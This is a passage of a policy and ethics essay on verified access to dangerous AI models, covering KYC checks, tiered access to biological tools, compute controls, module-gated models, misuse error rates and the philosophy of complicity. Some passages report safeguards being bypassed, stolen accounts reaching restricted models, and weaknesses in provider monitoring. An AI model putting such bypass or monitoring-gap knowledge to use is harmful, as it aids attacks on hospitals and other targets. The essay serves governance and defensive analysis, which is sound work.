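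The provider then screens the model's output. Suppose an influenza vaccine researcher generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit her declared purpose, and she continues her work. If someone who said he was studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, produces similar sequences, the mismatch triggers a closer review. The provider also watches for patterns over time, such as repeated flags or access at odd hours. Software can flag users, but a person has to decide whether to suspend them.

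Comparing declared purpose with behaviour helps catch a researcher whose plans change, as in case B. An influenza researcher who wanted to build a weapon would be much harder to catch, because her outputs would match her declared purpose. Feldman and colleagues accept that careful insiders are difficult to detect and that a hostile state could set up a front institution. A flag also gives the provider a reason to doubt a particular user. If nobody reads the mitochondria alert, for example, the provider is in case D.

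The main penalty is loss of access. A user who lies about his purpose loses his own access, and an institution that keeps vouching for bad users can lose access for everybody in it. Providers would also share their exclusion lists, so that a banned user could not move to a competitor. Sharing strengthens the penalty but also makes errors worse, because a researcher whom one company banned by mistake could be shut out of every other. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the system.

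Researchers without an institution need one to sponsor them, vet them and oversee their work. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people outside cutting-edge research to use the most dangerous tools independently, and they treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. But an institution might refuse because of the paperwork or because it has never heard of the applicant, so an independent scientist with few contacts could look dangerous for reasons unrelated to risk.

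### Does vouching move the blame?

Feldman and colleagues say that institutions implicitly accept responsibility for vetting the people they vouch for, and that this reduces the provider's exposure to risk. They also say that the institution and the provider share responsibility, because the institution knows the researcher and only the provider can see what the researcher does with the model. These claims are compatible only if vouching moves some of the provider's responsibility to the institution and leaves the rest with the provider.

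Suppose a vaccine institute vouches for a virologist even though his colleagues have reported threats he made, and he then uses the model to design something harmful. The provider could not have known about the threats and had good reason to trust the institute. The institute is therefore to blame for misjudging him, and it would be unfair to hold the provider responsible for that mistake.

But the provider made decisions that the institute could not make. It put the institute on its trusted list, chose how much of the model to open, and monitored the results. If it admitted institutes that signed for anybody because they were good customers, or ignored the virologist's flagged outputs for a month, the institute's signature is no defence. Vouching can shift the blame for a judgment about a person, but the provider is still responsible for what it knew or did itself.

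Banking rules differ on whether a bank is responsible when it relies on another institution's check of a customer and that check fails. Under the US identification rule, regulators do not hold the bank responsible if its reliance was reasonable and the other institution is also regulated and has agreed by contract to do the work and certify it each year. This exception covers only identification, so the bank must still monitor its own accounts. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, also allows reliance on others but leaves ultimate responsibility with the bank, which gives it a reason to check their work.

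Blame for misuse need not be a fixed amount that the provider and the vouching institution divide between them. Compensation can be divided that way, and OpenAI's biology terms, for example, make the institution cover certain claims against the company. But if the institute ignored the threats and the provider ignored the alerts, each did something seriously wrong, and neither's fault reduces the other's. If both were careful and the virologist deceived them, perhaps only he is to blame. Vouching therefore increases the number of parties that could be at fault, but does not ensure that any of them is at fault when misuse occurs.

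This depends on what the institution promised. An administrator who confirms that someone works there has not judged that person's intentions, and a provider that treats the confirmation as a character reference is making its own mistake. Two checkers can also be worse than one if each assumes the other is doing the difficult part. The institution might skip its inquiry because the provider screens outputs, while the provider tolerates strange outputs because the institution vouched for the user. Feldman and colleagues guard against this by giving each side separate duties. A written statement of what the institution is confirming would also help, since an implicit assurance would be hard to rely on after a disaster.

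### Tiers for biological tools

In Feldman and colleagues' design, the provider always hosts the model, but many academic developers publish theirs for anyone to download. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, covers both practices. It grades a tool by how much it could help someone cause biological harm, then sets the conditions for access according to whether users get the whole model or only send requests to a hosted copy.

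| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the whole model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of many organisms' proteins or genomes, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
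| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The checks get stricter down the table. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must join a video call or present government ID, and provide evidence of scientific work, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the checker reviews grant documents or the institution's oversight of the work, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans and so also vouches for the user, probably without realising it.

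Hosted use gets lighter checks because the provider can still monitor and stop it. Even counting a user's queries can reveal unusual activity, and the provider can then ask questions or refuse to answer. Once a model is downloaded, the developer can rely only on the licence terms. At levels 3 and 4 these should forbid passing the model on, but the developer cannot recall a copy.

The developer of a downloadable model must justify, on the day of release, choosing a form of release that leaves it unable to notice or stop misuse. It can't ignore alerts it never receives, but that doesn't make it safer from blame. Carter and Butchello address this by requiring more evidence before a download than before hosted use.

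The interviews behind the framework suggest that many developers would struggle to check users themselves. Universities have high staff turnover and little money for vetting, so Carter and Butchello propose shared platforms that would vet users and host the tools. They do not say who would owe compensation or an apology if a platform admitted the wrong person. They expect due diligence from whoever decides on access, but accept that the decisions will depend on good-faith judgment. This standard is close to the reasonable belief required of US banks.

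They take exclusion more seriously than most. They want flexible criteria because tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. A free hosted tool can also open access to scientists who lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded one. Privacy problems are harder to fix. One interviewee said that some scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation. A platform run by the US government could also put off users abroad.

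### Choosing defenders first

Advocates of a cybersecurity strategy called differential access ask which defenders most need a capability and how to get it to them before attackers have something similar, rather than which applicants are safe. A developer rates the model's skill at attacks on a scale from non-expert to well-funded state. It also rates defenders by how securely they can handle the tool and how many other people depend on them. Weak models can go to everyone, while a very dangerous one might go only to a few companies whose software is very widely used.

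The developer can vet applicants itself or use an outside accreditor, which may be fairer when an applicant competes with the developer. Approval can expire when the defender finishes the job that justified it. Until then, the defender logs in with strong credentials and accepts monitoring. But the logs that would expose a misuser also contain the defender's own weaknesses and its clients' data, so a thief could use them to choose whom to attack.

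The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes a broader version of this objection. If the law made AI companies ask every business how many of its accounts did security work, and what kind, some businesses might avoid security work altogether. The essay argues for stiffer penalties, better enforcement and better defences before any general mandate. But it accepts that KYC may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas, which is roughly where Anthropic and OpenAI now use it.

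Advocates of differential access have also suggested that governments deal with mistakes by offering a legal safe harbour. A developer that kept to stated safeguards would face no liability for opening a stated range of capabilities. The British system of consent protects a bank for one transaction at a time, whereas a safe harbour would protect a whole programme in advance. It would remove the fear of lawsuits that might otherwise keep a developer from helping defenders. It would not settle whether a developer was morally to blame if it followed the safeguards knowing that they did not work.

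Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but they often lack the money and staff to qualify for a powerful model. One remedy is to give access to security firms that protect many such organisations. For the most dangerous models, the developer or a government could keep the model in-house and test other people's defences as a service. It would then have no outside users to vouch for or be deceived by, but it would be carrying out the attacks itself and would have to make sure that each target's owner had agreed.

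### Checks on computing power

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal applies KYC a step earlier, to the cloud companies that rent out the computing power needed to train powerful models. The checks would start above a threshold, initially about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, so only a handful of customers would face them. The cloud company would identify the customer and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It would also watch for growing use, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold.

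This design is attractive because a cloud company already counts chip-hours for billing, so it can monitor customers without reading their data. The same privacy is a weakness, because the company cannot easily confirm what a customer says the computing is for. Egan and Heim want penalties for cloud companies that deliberately fail to comply, which would make a company answerable for its checks rather than for what someone later does with the model. They also prefer cloud access to selling chips, which cannot be recalled, because a cloud company can stop supplying a customer at any time.

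The US government took up parts of the idea slowly. A 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to draft identity rules for cloud services. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed to similar KYC rules in other industries. Companies would also have had to report when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large model with potential for malicious hacking. As Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. The proposal was still not law in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

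Customer checks came in through export controls instead. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip sales to China if the recipient used "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. In the same month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access directly, but it has not become law.

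BIS issued an interim rule anyway, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The duty also applies to data-centre operators who had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule without the bill.

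Under the rule, WilmerHale explains, a supplier is presumed to know of a violation if a foreign data centre refuses or is unable to show that it complies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers come from the listed countries. A supplier therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant. The rule is much narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme in that it depends on where a customer is based, so it would not cover an American company training a dangerous model at home.

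### A gate inside the model

Whoever checks users, the provider still has to keep the capability from those who fail. Refusals and filters leave it inside the model, where a clever prompt may bring it out. Training a separate model for each group of users, without the restricted material, would be safer but very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, GRAM, which puts each restricted subject in a part of the model that the provider can switch off.

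Each layer of the model has a large shared block and a small module for each restricted subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, the shared block and the virology module both process it. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the shared parts only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared block works with or without it. To serve an unverified user, the provider switches off the virology module, which removes most of the virology knowledge.

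The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It trained on 16 billion tokens (word fragments) of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues scored each version by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to do equally well on a subject) ÷ (that ordinary model's full training)

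A score of 1 means the version does as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A good gate scores near 1 on permitted subjects and as low as possible on forbidden ones. GRAM came close to separately trained models on both counts, and it produced five versions in one training run instead of five. Its four modules can be switched on in any combination, giving sixteen possible versions. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by briefly training the model on about half a million tokens of forbidden text. GRAM resisted this about as well as the separate models did, while a method that erases knowledge after training lost most of its effect.

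GRAM did better than separate models trained on filtered data when half the training data had no subject labels, as would be the case for much real data. It scored 0.60 on forbidden subjects, where lower is better, against 0.85 for the filtered models, because a filter cannot remove unlabelled material. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, though some of it reflects general skill with language rather than knowledge of the subject. Removal became more thorough as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method at the scale of leading models or after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that some subjects may overlap too much to separate. Cybersecurity looks like one, since the knowledge needed to repair software includes much of what an attacker needs.

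A gate like this would let a provider give a vaccine researcher only the virology module, so someone who stole her account could not use it to write exploits. It would not stop a dishonest virologist from misusing the virology module, because the provider would have switched it on for him.

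## Does the check add to misuse or reduce it? Baselines and error rates

After the hospital attack, a critic might say that Calder's verified access helped a criminal, and Calder might reply that its checks keep criminals out. Both can be right, because each compares verified access with a different alternative, or baseline.

Calder could have released no model, released one that refused to write exploits for anybody, or let everybody use it for exploits. Verified access adds to misuse compared with no release or with refusals for everybody, because it gives more people the capability and a few of them will be criminals. It reduces misuse compared with open release, because it leaves most of the criminals out.

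An Anthropic test suggests how much approval adds to what an ordinary user can do. The company had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage cyber operations five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt, while 4 attempts succeeded with the Defense Access settings and 34 with the Red Team Access settings. A misuser whom Anthropic approved by mistake would gain the same advantage. Safeguards that apply to everyone can also be bypassed. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that government investigators got past those of four widely used chatbots in under 12 hours of testing each, so some misusers would have got part of what they wanted without approval.

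The effect of Wybitul's proposal for matching credentials to answers depends on what the provider does now. If the provider asks for credentials only where it currently refuses, some honest users gain and none lose. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer, because the provider can make the check strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. A few would still get answers they would otherwise have been denied. If the provider asks for credentials where it currently answers freely, safety improves but honest users are inconvenienced.

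The government's interventions in June 2026 show the same contrast. Anthropic's partners had no access to Mythos 5 the day before the government cleared them, so approval gave them something new. OpenAI was aiming to make GPT-5.6 Sol more broadly available within weeks, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, so in that case the approval rule mainly delayed other people's access.

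### Choosing a baseline

A regulator who wants to know whether compulsory checks would lower misuse should use what the provider would otherwise have done as the baseline. This baseline is a poor test of blame. Suppose two companies run identical checks and admit identical customers, but the first had planned to open its model to everybody and the second had planned to refuse everybody. Measured this way, the first company's check prevented most of the misuse, while the second's added some. But the companies did the same thing, and the first should not get credit for having had a worse plan.

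When assigning blame, it makes more sense to ask what the provider could properly have done instead. Calder can't easily use open release as the baseline, since it had decided that the capability was too dangerous for the public. Before the programme began, it refused everybody. Compared with that, opening access adds some misuse, and Calder has to justify the programme by the good it does.

The check can contribute to misuse indirectly, even if only the grant of access does direct harm. Calder would not have granted access without a check, and if it trusts the check too much, it may open more of the model than it should.

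The benefits of access can be large. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic has rated more than 33,000 of the flaws found through the project as critical or high severity. However, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck.

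Some of these flaws would have come to light anyway. A social-media post in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper on 13 large US firms that received Mythos Preview in April. They disclosed about 120% more flaws compared with 267 Chinese firms, which could not get the model, but only about 40% more compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic had picked the 13 firms itself. Still, a critic who would have preferred no release has to count the attacks that defenders prevented with the model, and nobody has measured those or the attacks that verified access has made possible.

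### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people apply to Calder and 20 of them mean harm. Calder admits 2 of the 20. It also admits 95% of the 9,980 honest applicants, which is 9,481 people.

harmful share before the check = 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%

harmful share after the check = 2 ÷ (2 + 9,481) ≈ 0.02%

The share of misusers is almost ten times lower among the people Calder approved than among those who applied. Calder supplies 2 misusers under verified access, whereas it would have supplied none with no release and 20 with open release. The 20 is probably too low, because open release would also attract people who did not apply because of the check.

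Calder rejected 499 honest people along with the 18 would-be misusers, so about 97% of those it refused had done nothing wrong. If providers shared lists of rejected applicants, rather than lists of users banned for misuse, nearly everyone on them would be innocent.

These results depend on the check stopping a much larger share of misusers than of honest people. If Calder looked only at passports and professional certificates, it might admit 95% of both groups. That would let in 19 of the 20 misusers and leave the harmful share at 0.2%. A dishonest applicant may have a professional record to show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company shut down, describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments from two of the companies he had broken into and extorted.

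So far the example assumes that a misuser without Calder's help does nothing. Suppose instead that half of the 20 could get the same capability from someone else. Ten attacks would then happen even if Calder released nothing. There would be 11 under verified access and 20 under open release. With verified access, Calder supplies two misusers but adds only one attack, because the other misuser would have got the capability from someone else.

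Then suppose thieves take over 0.05% of the honest users' accounts, or about 5 accounts. Calder would then have about 7 misusers, so most of them never applied.

| | No release | Verified access | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants with access | 0 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Applicants who mean harm, with access | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Of those, people with no other source | 0 | 1 | 10 |
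| Thieves using an honest user's account | 0 | About 5 | None, since they could open their own |

If Calder's check were perfect, about 5 misusers would remain. If Calder instead kept its current check and halved the rate of theft, slightly fewer would remain, between 4 and 5. This result depends on the number of accounts, because thefts rise with every honest user Calder admits. A programme with only 500 users and the same theft rate would expect about one stolen account every four such periods.

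The example counts people, but some misusers can do far more harm than others. Seven misusers among more than 9,000 defenders may be acceptable if the worst likely outcome is a ransom demand that the hospital can recover from, but would not be if one of the seven could start an epidemic. The hospital can also object that Calder supplied the man who attacked it, however low the share of misusers and however many others Calder turned away. Whether supplying him makes Calder blameworthy is a separate question.

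### Would they get it elsewhere?

The assumption that half the misusers have another source is the easiest to check against events, because AI companies forecast when others will catch up. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

The first rivals appeared sooner than Anthropic forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already available when Anthropic made the forecast. It was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistage attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights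 for two weeks to test its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now arrived. They work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the two models scored similarly on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open model, were easy to bypass.

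Other evidence suggests a longer delay. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, those models predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may have caught up on one kind of task and not on others. Nor had "many" companies caught up by the summer. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that a joint British and American evaluation a month before GLM-5.3 gave another Chinese model, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The evaluators' own account is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

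UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for models from the first half of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. By November, the testing firm Vals was comparing a restricted OpenAI model with a downloadable one from DeepSeek in simulated company networks. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's model met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, with OpenAI's model meeting 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's meeting 21. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

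The share of misusers with another source therefore depends on how long the model has been out. When a company launches its strongest restricted model, hardly anyone can get the equivalent elsewhere. Half a year later many people can, though perhaps not for the hardest attacks. If the hospital attack came a month after Calder opened access, Calder could hardly argue that the misuser had alternatives. That argument would be more plausible after a year, unless Calder had moved its approved users to a newer model by then, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

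The more a provider argues that attackers could get the same capability elsewhere, the weaker the case for its own verification programme. If any criminal can download an equivalent, an error in the check adds little misuse, but the check also prevents little and still turns honest people away. Errors matter more when no equivalent exists, which is also when the check is worth having. A company that called a capability too dangerous to release has to explain what changed if it says after an attack that the attacker could have found it anywhere.

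Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, accepts the consequence. He argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because they can turn to open models, and that policy should concentrate on the effects of the misuse. His argument covers people with the skill to run an open model and make it do what they want. An article in Lawfare calls open models extremely useful for many kinds of attack, but says that the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 fell short of its leading American contemporaries at finding and exploiting flaws. Misusers with little skill may depend more on a strong, easy-to-use restricted model, and their attacks are the least likely to have happened without it.

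It also matters where else the misuser could get the capability. He can get an open-weight model whatever Calder does, but another company that verifies its users might have turned him away. If every company excused its own errors by pointing to the others, each would be relying on the others to make the same errors, while hoping they did not.

Even an open model may depend on companies that restrict their own. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using fraudulent accounts to train its models on Claude's answers, in more than 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July. Anthropic says Z.ai also targeted the cyber capabilities of another US developer's top model before releasing GLM-5.3, and gave up on Fable because of its stronger safeguards. Anthropic has not shown how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from this. But if a provider's poorly protected general model helped to create the alternative,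 the provider has less reason to deny responsibility for it.

### Stolen accounts and uninvited users

The best-documented failure of a restricted programme, the unapproved group's use of Mythos Preview in April, did not involve an error in vetting customers. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and, according to a source, could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group still had access when Fortune reported the incident. Even perfect vetting of Anthropic's initial partners, about 50 at the time, would not have kept this group out.

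Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly to reach a then-unreleased Claude model, but failed to reach it. Anthropic says that criminals have also tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The 0.05% in the example could be too low or too high, because verified accounts attract more determined thieves than ordinary accounts do but often have better protection.

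Sugue reports that thefts of ordinary access hit financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen account or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and any investigator will at first attribute those attacks to the owner. One campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and members of an extortion group used a single victim's key for about three weeks.

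If that last victim had replaced its keys every seven days, as Anthropic's Red Team customers must, the group's stolen key would have stopped working within a week. Replacing keys doesn't help if the thief has left software on the victim's computer that collects each new one, and Anthropic found criminals doing this too.

### Misuse by approved users

Far less is public about the people the companies approved. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many people apply for its cybersecurity programme, how many it rejects, how many approved users it has suspended for misuse, or how many verified accounts have been stolen. Those four numbers would replace most of the invented ones above, and the companies must have at least the first three.

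The enforcement reports don't supply the missing rates. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. The 832 are only the cases with enough detail to study, and calculating a rate would require the number of accounts in use. The published summary also doesn't separate verified users from others.

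Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes no misuse involving Fable or the Mythos class except one attempt to train a rival model on their answers. The misusers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which anyone could sign up for. This is encouraging, and it suggests that criminals did a great deal of harm without the restricted models. But Anthropic selected notable cases, and it can only report what it detected.

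With about 200 partners, the Mythos programme was also too small for an absence of cases to prove much. If we count each partner as one user and borrow the invented rate of 0.2%, we would expect 0.4 misusers among them, and a two-in-three chance of finding none even if Anthropic's vetting had no effect. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.02% of approved users are misusers, a company would need to see no misuse among about 15,000 of them and be sure that it had missed none. Until the companies publish figures on that scale, we can reasonably hope that their checks work, but we can't conclude that they do.

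### What the numbers imply for monitoring

An initial check can't catch accounts that are stolen later or users who later turn to misuse, so Calder has to find its seven misusers by monitoring what accounts do. Suppose its detectors flag all seven, along with 1% of the accounts in honest use. That would produce about 95 false alarms, and only about one flagged account in fifteen would belong to a misuser. If Calder suspended every account on the first alarm, it would cut off many defenders, some of them during an emergency. If it got used to ignoring alarms, it would end up in case D.

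A second identity check helps at this point. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, the company can require users to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. In Calder's case, the five thieves would have trouble presenting the owners' passports and matching their faces. A few honest users would also fail, as some of OpenAI's did, and would need a quick way to appeal.

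If the two misusers Calder approved had used their own names, they would pass because they are the account holders. They would remain among about 90 honest users with alarms against them, and Calder could tell them apart only by looking at their work. An alert that someone has tested a hospital outside his agreed scope is much stronger evidence of misuse than a general alarm about exploits, which a penetration tester sets off every day. To detect such a breach, Calder needs a record of which systems each user has permission to attack, and an employee with time to compare that record with the user's work.

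## What makes someone an assistor: contribution, knowledge and purpose

The hospital wants to know whether Calder helped the man who attacked it, and a low error rate doesn't answer that question. Helping with an attack is easy to confuse with enabling it, causing it, failing to prevent it or benefiting from it, and how responsible Calder is depends on which of these it did.

Anyone who contributes to a harm enables it, but an assistor is also responsible enough for the contribution to share the blame. A pharmacist who fills a flawlessly forged prescription enables the poisoning that follows, but she is not an assistor, because she had no way of knowing. Some philosophers use "enable" more narrowly. The 2026 paper *An ethical defense of safer supply*, on whether services for drug users are complicit in drug use, takes its terms from the philosopher Gregory Mellema. For Mellema, enabling a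 harm means contributing a key ingredient, facilitating it means making it more likely, and condoning it means endorsing it. If Red sells Pat a gun to murder Zed, Red enables the murder, and if he tells Pat where to find Zed, he facilitates it. On this account either act makes Red complicit.

Causing a wrong means getting the other person to commit it. Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) gives the example of someone who pays a hitman to kill an enemy. Calder did nothing like this. In case B, the tester's debts gave him a reason to attack, and Calder supplied the means.

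Gardner thinks a mere failure to prevent a wrong can sometimes be complicity, though it usually isn't, because people are better placed to control their own conduct than other people's. In Gardner's example, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child. If the parent instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer, though the parent may be complicit. A neighbour who never noticed the tester's plans was badly placed to stop him, whereas Calder in case D had the alerts and could close the account.

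Someone can benefit from a wrong after it is over. Calder collected the misuser's subscription fees and may owe them to the hospital, but keeping the money did not help the attack happen. Goodin and Lepora, a philosopher and a humanitarian doctor, similarly argue that pardoning a past wrong may be objectionable but does not contribute to it.

People who carry out a wrong together are principals rather than assistors, and each bears full responsibility. The communication scholar Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. An AI company that adapted its model to a gang's plan would be in the same position. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for particular customers, but it did so to serve defenders' plans.

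### The argument that Calder is an assistor

The case against Calder has four premises:

1. By supplying the capability, Calder contributes to the misuse.
2. Calder foresees that some of the users it approves will misuse the capability.
3. Whoever knowingly contributes to a wrong assists it.
4. Checking a user does not cancel the contribution.

If all four premises are true, Calder assists the misuse. A careful company should be as worried by this argument as a careless one, because none of the premises is about how good the checks were.

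### Does the misuser's free choice break the link?

Calder's most natural reply to the claim that it contributed is that the misuser decided to attack. That free choice explains why Calder is a possible assistor rather than the attacker, but it can't also show that Calder isn't an assistor. The reason comes from an influential 1985 article by the criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish, which Capps explains in a doctoral thesis. Kadish holds that, under the common law's doctrine of intervening causes, a person's free decision to do something is treated as his own doing and not as the effect of what somebody else did earlier. Someone who lends a gun therefore does not cause the shooting in the way that someone who drops a match causes a fire. The law needs a separate idea of complicity because it could not hold the lender responsible on the basis of causation alone.

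Gardner rejects Kadish's view of causation. He argues that a hitman's freedom to change his mind after accepting the job is no different, causally, from a change of wind after somebody throws a ball. The customer causes the killing through the hitman, and that makes the customer an accomplice. For Gardner, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, accomplices by affecting what principals do.

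The philosopher Olle Blomberg goes further in *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action*. He compares a man who shoots his victim with a man who brings about the same death through another person, who kills freely. Blomberg argues that the other person's free choice does not in itself make the man who acted through them less blameworthy, though both may be fully to blame. But that man wants the victim dead, while Calder wants no harm to the hospital. Blomberg's argument therefore removes one excuse, that someone else freely chose to do the harm, but it doesn't show that Calder is guilty.

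AI complicates the question because a model can carry out parts of an attack itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, can prepare an attack for a live address and test it. One of Capps's examples suggests that Calder is not the principal even if its model, running on its own machines, carries out the break-in. If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter commits the theft, because a person can commit a crime by means of an instrument. The tester who directs a model at the hospital is like Peter, and Calder is more like the company that operates the drone for him.

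### Would another supplier have done the same?

The misuser might have downloaded an open model if Calder had refused him. Gardner considers the arms dealer who says that somebody else would make the sale if he didn't. Gardner accepts that one dealer's retirement might not change the total number of arms deals. But the dealer must justify his own deals, and he can do so by pointing to other dealers only if he deals in order to prevent their sales, which few arms dealers do. A provider might say that it opened access so that security testers would use a model it can monitor instead of one that nobody can. If that really was its reason, it would be a reason of the right kind.

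Mellema reaches a similar result more directly, holding that Red, who supplied the murder weapon, is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. A reviewer of Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that the seller makes a difference to the killing in one sense and none in another, and finds Mellema's explanation of why the first sense matters sensible but shallow.

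The philosopher Christopher Kutz drops the requirement altogether, holding that people can be complicit in a wrong without making any difference to whether it happens. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the outcome, but every crew shared in what they did together. In law, *The Contribution of Complicity* defends a middle position, on which help must contribute significantly to the crime, but the crime need not have depended on it.

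The theories disagree about help that the misuser never uses. Gardner counts help as complicity only if it actually helps, and otherwise as a failed attempt. Lepora and Goodin also count potential contributions. In Reagle's account of their view, a backup assassin is a potentially essential contributor even if the first assassin hits the target, because he would have been needed had the first one missed. Suppose the tester in case B has a Calder account but carries out the whole attack with a downloaded model. Gardner would say Calder did not contribute, while Lepora and Goodin could call it a potential contributor. Gardner's answer seems better for a supplier who meant no harm, since the backup assassin is blameworthy largely because he was ready to kill, whereas Calder was only ready to serve a customer.

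None of this clears Calder in the four cases, because its model makes a real difference to the attack in each. In Case C, though, the accusation has to rest on Calder's model having answered the thief, since Calder never admitted him.

### What Calder foresees

Calder expects a few of its thousands of approved users to misuse their access but can't say which ones, much as an insurer expects fires. It runs detectors because it expects misuse, so it can't claim to be surprised when it finds some. But foreseeing that some user will attack somebody is different from knowing that this tester will attack this hospital, and the argument against Calder moves from the first to the second.

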